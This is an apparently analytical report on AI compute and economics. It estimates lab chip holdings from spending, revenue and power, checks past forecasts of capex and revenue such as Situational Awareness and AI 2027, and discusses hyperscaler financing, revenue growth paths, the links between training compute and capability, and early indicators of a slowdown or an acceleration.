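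At the $1.60 an hour that OpenAI paid per H100e in late 2025, a yearly rate of $40 billion would rent 2.9 million H100e. If half of the money went on compute at $4.50 an hour instead, the total would be only 1.9 million. Anthropic's short-term prices aren't public, so we can't tell from its bill alone which figure is closer. But when compute is scarce, a lab's spending rises faster than its number of chips, so an estimate based on spending and the lower price would be too high.

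Revenue is an even less reliable guide to compute. Anthropic's compute spending was 148% of its revenue in 2025, but 55% in the first half of 2026 and about 59% in the third quarter. A forecaster who applied the 2025 ratio to third-quarter revenue would have predicted $25 billion of compute spending, two and a half times the actual amount. The ratio fell because revenue grew much faster than spending, which could reflect better models, higher prices or a smaller share of compute going to research. OpenAI's ratio was 125% in 2025, so it isn't safe to apply one lab's ratio to another either.

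### When agreement isn't independent evidence

Two estimates can agree because both are right or because one was used to produce the other. Epoch AI's databases share many inputs. Its estimate of xAI's chips, for example, comes from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so comparing the two can't reveal a mistake in that analysis. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of its chip-ownership data when estimating what is inside a data centre. That prevents circular calculations within the database, but users can still create them.

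For example, the 99 tracked sites have 15.7 GW of IT power and an estimated 46% of the world's running AI compute. Dividing 15.7 by 0.46 gives about 34 GW for the world. The 46% comes from comparing the sites with chip sales, so the 34 GW depends on the sales estimate, even though it looks like an estimate from satellite images. If the sales estimate were 20% too high, the 34 GW would be too high by about the same proportion and would still seem to agree with the number of chips sold.

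| Comparison | Shared input | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked sites scaled up to the world, against chip sales | Chip sales determine the coverage estimate | Almost nothing about the world total |
| xAI's chips against its data centres | The same analysis of the sites | Nothing |
| Cost of tracked sites against capex | Site cost is power multiplied by a standard price | Power, price and AI's share together |
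| DeepMind's compute against Google's chips | The first is a share of the second | Nothing about Google's total |
| OpenAI's power against its cloud bill | Both describe OpenAI's own records | Conversion to chips, and the bill |
| Nvidia's hyperscale revenue against capex | None; buyers and seller report separately | Size and timing of purchases |

The estimate for Anthropic depends on several other datasets. Its power figure comes from OpenAI, its mix of Nvidia chips from Epoch AI's model of OpenAI, and its power per Trainium2 chip from the data-centre tracker. Amazon's announcement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had landed provides a partly independent check. Half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW would power about 800,000 Trainium2 chips, or 58% of Amazon's total. That share is plausible for Amazon's largest outside customer for the chips, but many other shares would also be plausible.

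The chip and spending estimates share a less visible source, SemiAnalysis. Its figures for Nvidia racks help set both the $26 billion in the cost model and the chip prices that Epoch AI uses to convert Nvidia's revenue into chip counts. If both inputs were 10% too high, the true number of Nvidia chips sold would be 10% above the estimate, and so would the gigawatts of Nvidia equipment that a given budget could buy. Both estimates would be too low by the same proportion, so they would agree as closely as before.

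## How far can these trends be projected?

Enough figures for 2026 are now available to check forecasts made up to two and a half years ago. Most forecasts of capital spending were too low, while some revenue forecasts were too high and others too low.

### How did earlier forecasts do?

In February 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run-rates, starting from the date each first reached $1 billion. OpenAI's was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the curves would meet in August at about $43 billion. The 90% interval for the date was February 2026 to April 2027. The reported run-rates crossed around the start of April, at roughly $25 billion, though the two labs book cloud sales differently.

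The table works backwards and forwards from a crossover in mid-August.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Trend ($bn) | Reported ($bn) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | Anthropic | 18 | 30 | +66% |
| End of March | OpenAI | 27 | 24 | −12% |
| End of July | Anthropic | 39 | 65 | +66% |
| August | OpenAI | 43 | over 40 | up to −7% |
| End of October | Anthropic | 69 | 80 (Sacra's estimate) | +15% |
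| End of November | OpenAI | 61 | about 50 | −19% |

More careful methods predicted the crossover date less accurately. Epoch AI also tried a curve for Anthropic in which growth changed to 7-fold a year in July 2025. The statistical evidence favoured this version by 7 to 1, but it put the crossover in December. OpenAI reportedly expected 2.2-fold growth and Anthropic at most 4-fold, which from their starting points would put the crossover in mid-2027. OpenAI's forecast has held up well, since 2.2-fold growth from $21 billion gives $46 billion at the end of the year. Anthropic had passed its forecast by the end of March or soon after.

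Forecasts of capital spending erred more consistently. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported a common forecast that five companies, including Oracle, would together spend more than $600 billion in 2026, up 36% from 2025. That implies they spent about $441 billion in 2025. Four of them now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, so the group's spending would grow by at least 63% even if Oracle spent nothing. The forecast of "more than $600 billion" was correct, but a plan based on $600 billion would be at least $120 billion too low.

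Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). The companies' own January guidance was much closer to the July figure. *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that Goldman Sachs projected a combined $1.15 trillion for 2025 through 2027. Its figures imply that the four largest hyperscalers spent $360–390 billion in 2025. Adding their 2026 guidance brings the total to about $1.1 trillion, before any spending in 2027.

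The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that Big Tech capex would pass $500 billion in 2026, according to *AI Forecasting*. Lee also forecast revenue of $30 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI will probably finish the year at around $35 billion if its run-rate stays near $50 billion. Anthropic had already taken in $33 billion by September.

Two scenarios of fast AI progress also included figures for 2026. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted a 1 GW cluster with about 1 million H100e by 2026. The investor site Stock Alarm marked this as correct early in the year, counting announced sites as well as live ones. If only live capacity is counted, the prediction came true a little later. New Carlisle probably passed 1 GW of facility power in March, and Colossus 2 had more than 1 million H100e by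 mid-June.

Aschenbrenner's next figure is a 10 GW cluster by 2028. If the single-site record keeps doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW of IT power, it will reach about 7 GW of IT power, or 8.5 GW of facility power, at the end of 2028. Current building plans look slower, since Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest sites under construction, should have only about 2.1 GW of IT power at the end of 2029. A cluster could still reach 10 GW by linking several campuses.

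The essay also roughly projected that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026. In the spring, a two-year scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, rated revenue as clearly behind that projection. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion. You and Bye cite an Exponential View estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. The projection was therefore about right, or even low, if it referred to the whole industry, but too high if it referred to a single lab.

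*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had a different pattern of errors. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later in 2026 the project raised this estimate to 70–90%. Yet revenue was ahead of the scenario, as one of the grading report's authors wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. A reader who tracked only revenue would have thought that AI was progressing faster than the scenario, although the project's overall measure showed it progressing more slowly.

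### How much will companies spend in 2027?

Fitzgerald of Platformonomics thinks the four largest hyperscalers will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the AI market. Amazon and Alphabet have said their spending will rise substantially but have not given figures.

The four companies could reach $1 trillion in annual capital spending even if growth slowed sharply. That total averages $250 billion a quarter, 19% more than they spent in the third quarter of 2026. If they meet their guidance for the fourth quarter, growth of about 6% a quarter after that would be enough, compared with 22% in the third quarter.

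Other forecasts give larger totals, mainly because they cover more companies. In August, Morgan Stanley forecast $1.2 trillion for cloud companies worldwide, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports S&P Global Ratings' forecast for six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies to the usual five and expects more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

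The last column of the table applies each forecast's growth rate to the same four companies, starting from $730 billion in 2026.

| Forecast | Companies | 2027 ($bn) | Growth | Four companies at that rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, August | Cloud companies worldwide | 1,200 | 30% | 950 |
| Platformonomics, October | 4 | about 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| TrendForce, October | 9 | over 1,500 | 60% | 1,170 |

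Forecasters have kept raising their estimates. Morgan Stanley added $170 billion to its 2027 figure after one quarter's results, and TrendForce raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60%. After a year in which the outcome far exceeded the consensus, $1 trillion looks more cautious than bold.

Some of the extra money will pay for higher prices. TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the average price of a server rack, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). If prices rose 10%, a 37% rise in spending would buy only about 25% more equipment.

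### Can the companies pay for it?

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that cash capex at five hyperscalers was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter. Starting the cash-flow trend at different points moved the crossover to anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, and a seasonal adjustment delayed it by about one quarter.

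The crossover seems to have come on schedule. The four largest companies' trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell from $151 billion in June 2026 to $62 billion in September, so their free cash flow in the third quarter was $88 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. They averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was typical of that year, they ran a combined deficit of about $36 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI had already put Oracle in deficit, so including it would make the total worse.

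The dates for individual companies were less accurate. Epoch AI's trends put Alphabet's crossing in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, but both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A single quarter can be misleading, though. Alphabet's $9.1 billion deficit came partly from building up an inventory of TPU systems to sell and paying a European Commission fine.

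The companies are covering the gap with outside financing. By June, five of them had raised $255 billion in 2026 from new shares and bonds, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). FactSet (2026) also lists large leases as a source of funding. In *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, Saxena (2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Arete expects the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. The forecast's starting date isn't clear, but it probably begins after the start of 2026, because including all of that year would leave only about $1.07 trillion for 2027 and 2028 together.

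Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic gives the main evidence that lenders would provide that much. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of this debt, $24 billion of which pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise could be worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because some of that difference may reflect the fact that the unsupported debt is repaid last.

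Investors arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, and some took the risk without a guarantee. Epoch AI therefore thinks that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute. The evidence is good for deals of this size, but Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the equipment alone for 20 GW would cost up to $690 billion, twenty times the first deal. The protections could also fail together. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would find it harder to pay, used chips would lose value, and Broadcom's sales would suffer.

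The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck. It drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three neoclouds that have no search or retail business to fund their chip purchases. Both views can be right about the companies they describe. A funding shortage would probably affect the neoclouds well before Alphabet.

The size of the economy is a firmer limit, though a more distant one. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will total around $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and Epoch AI puts a similar sum at almost 1% of world output. If AI investment grew 70% a year and the economy stayed the same size, the share would be about 1.7% in 2027, 2.9% in 2028 and 4.9% in 2029. Spending can stay on trend in 2027 without any unusual change in the economy. By the end of the decade, staying on trend would require either that AI had made the economy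 much larger or that a large share of resources had shifted to AI from other uses.

### When do the labs run out of headroom?

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing roughly 4-fold a year and the world's stock had just tripled. If these rates continued:

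share after *t* years = starting share × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

- Time for the share to double: ln 2 ÷ ln (4/3) ≈ 2.4 years
- Share after five years, starting from 20%: 20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%
- Time to reach 100%: ln 5 ÷ ln (4/3) ≈ 5.6 years

Epoch AI rounds the first two results to 2.5 years and about 80%. Other labs want the same chips, so the headroom could disappear sooner. The five largest labs had about 38% of running compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, they would need the world's entire stock by spring 2029. Slower growth in chip production would also reduce the time left. If the world's stock grew 2.7-fold a year, the two labs would go from 20% to 100% of it in 4.1 years instead of 5.6.

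OpenAI has forecast data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold a year previously. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so its compute could still grow nearly as fast as before.

Once a lab can't take a larger share of the world's compute, it can quadruple its own only if the world's total also quadruples. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for chip output, measured in computing power, to quadruple every year, spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI says more cautiously that spending would have to more than double every year, and thinks even that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

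Compute would keep growing even if growth in spending slowed. Suppose vendors sell 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million, and spending then stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year. The stock would still grow by about 81% in 2027 and 58% in 2028. A forecaster should expect growth to slow gradually, and labs could still shift compute between research and customers as priorities change.

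### Could revenue keep tripling?

You and Bye calculate that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would be as large as the current world economy after about six years. They call this "not really a reasonable forecast" and use it to show that growth must slow within six years unless AI transforms the economy. They also describe the usual path of a maturing industry, in which annual growth falls from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, and then to 20–30%. The table compares the two paths, using 25% for the final rate.

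| August | Tripling every year ($tn) | Maturing industry ($tn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 2027 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2028 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 2029 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| 2030 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 2032 | 77 | 1.8 |

The two paths are identical for the first year but differ about 40-fold by the sixth. The next year's revenue will therefore be little help in judging which path is more accurate, unless it falls well short of $315 billion. Even on the slower path, the two labs become a trillion-dollar business by 2030.

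One reason to expect slower growth is that 2026 may have been a one-off. Coding agents became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and revenue surged afterwards. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT came out, growing more than tenfold in 2023 before slowing to threefold growth in 2024. If most programmers who will pay for an agent already do, the next surge has to come from a new ability, such as running large projects or automating office work outside software.

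The case for continued growth is that the labs have already exceeded one set of expectations. Their combined revenue grew at a yearly rate of 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026, from a larger base each time. Each model improvement might also start its own wave of adoption. You and Bye think that even if models stopped improving, revenue would keep rising for a while as more people adopted the existing ones.

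The latest figures suggest slower growth. The total rose from $105 billion in the summer to about $130 billion in the autumn, roughly three months later, which is equivalent to 2.3-fold growth a year. But $80 billion of the later total is Sacra's estimate for Anthropic, and OpenAI's stall may reflect a problem at that company rather than weaker demand for AI.

Shortages of compute can also hold revenue down. In April, Axios reported that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. A lab has to order capacity before it knows how much customers will want, and ordering too much reduces its margins.

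Compute constraints probably wouldn't prevent the two labs' combined revenue from tripling once more. If they spent 60% of revenue on compute, about Anthropic's recent ratio, revenue of $315 billion would mean spending $189 billion, about double the roughly $90 billion a year they spend now. Their compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold a year, so a doubling is well within the trend, as long as rising prices don't absorb the money.

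### What do the series say about capability?

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to forecast AI capability. Its model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. So far, the leading lab's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading lab would have when it first built an "automated coder". They define this as an AI so useful that the lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

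Suppose the leading lab has a revenue run-rate of $80 billion and an automated coder corresponds to a run-rate of $1 trillion. Revenue would then have to grow 12.5-fold, which is equivalent to a gain of about 16 ECI points.

- At 10-fold growth a year: 1.1 years
- At 6-fold growth: 1.4 years
- At 2.5-fold growth: 2.8 years

The AI Futures Project uses 5–7-fold as its central range for the current growth rate because it expects Anthropic's 10-fold growth to slow. The right threshold is also a guess, and raising it to $3 trillion adds about seven months at 6-fold growth.

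Linking revenue to capability rather than to the calendar lets the forecast respond to slower data-centre construction or to AI speeding up research. But the link is loose over short periods. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. If a tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to a 15-point gain in capability, those rates would imply gains of 5.8 and 2.5 points. Competition is a more likely explanation for the difference than a sudden halving of progress. The forecasters acknowledge that the model also leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much compute serves customers. They give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

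Compute seems more directly tied to capability, and some forecasts rely on it. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the research group METR, assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In the AI Futures Project's February grading, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at the observed 65% pace. Slower growth in training compute and staff would shift that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

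On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that weakens the link between a model's training compute and its capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. The count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter replied that the largest models could have exceeded 10²⁶ because the claim covers only "most" models.

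A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small relative to Anthropic's computing capacity. If training achieves 35% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100e would finish the run in about 17 days. Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 could finish it in a day and a half, or three days with 16-bit arithmetic. Nearly all of the lab's capacity over a year must therefore go to experiments, other models and serving customers, so a lab's chip count can't be used to predict the size of its next training run.

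This helps explain how Kaplan can also call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, four times the research compute makes software progress 1.9 times as fast, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a delayed return on compute. Tadepalli estimates that, once extra compute is included, AI assistance accounts for less than half of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, compared with METR's figure of 80%. The exact split is uncertain because the exponents used in the calculation are assumptions.

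Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than a frontier run of 10²⁶, so the ratio between these gains may be quite different at that scale.

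Kaplan's statement covers only Anthropic, which has reason to advertise its efficiency. But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the figure would hurt the company competitively, and that it wants regulators to use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more of its own models. *My picture of the present in AI* is consistent with the direction of Kaplan's statement, attributing perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to algorithms.

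OpenAI may train on a larger scale than Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. Outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and if Epoch AI has done the same with OpenAI's, the difference between the two companies is smaller than this estimate suggests. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The long-run trend of 4.3-fold annual growth in training compute is therefore least reliable for these leading models, which forecasters care about most.

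The timing of recent progress also suggests that chip counts alone are a weak guide to AI capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so capability sped up after growth in compute had slowed. Earlier chip purchases may have made the new methods possible, but nobody could have used them to predict when the acceleration would come.

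### What would change first?

The order depends on how quickly each series responds to a change and how soon outsiders see it.

| Indicator | First sign of a slowdown | First sign of an acceleration | When outsiders see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab revenue | Run-rates stay flat at several labs for two months or more | Monthly growth picks up at several labs | Within weeks |
| Capital spending | Companies cut guidance without blaming late deliveries | Companies raise guidance mid-year and buy more servers | About a month after the quarter |
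| Chip sales | Vendors lower their forecasts, then shipments level off | Shipments rise faster than the usual boost from a new generation | One to three months after the quarter |
| Live power | Developers clear less land and pause later phases | Developers start more sites and open finished parts early | Within weeks for construction, but new sites take a year or more to go live |

If demand weakened, revenue growth would probably slow first and live power growth last. Developers would finish most buildings already under construction, so power could keep growing for a year after customers stopped spending more. OpenAI's flat run-rate in October and November is the kind of signal to watch for, but it is weak evidence about the industry because Anthropic's revenue was probably still growing.

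In a supply shortage, sites open late and capex can fall even though customers want more. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance because of late deliveries while its cloud revenue was growing 48%, so the cut was not a sign of weak demand. When guidance is lowered, rising chip rental prices would suggest a shortage, while falling prices would suggest weak demand.

A financing squeeze would show up in interest rates before it affected any of the series in the table. Lenders might demand much more than 8.5% for debt without a supplier's guarantee, or refuse to lend without one. Neoclouds would then cut their plans, and hyperscalers that depend on them for capacity would follow.

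If demand drove an acceleration, revenue and rental prices would rise first, followed by guidance, chip orders and power. Better algorithms could raise revenue without those later increases, since a lab could serve more customers or charge more with the chips it already has. Revenue per H100e would then rise, but outsiders can estimate it only roughly and months late.

Faster progress inside a lab might not show up in any of the series at first. A lab could use a new model only for its own research and run it on chips that the trackers had already counted. The model would bring in revenue only after the lab released it or a product built with it.
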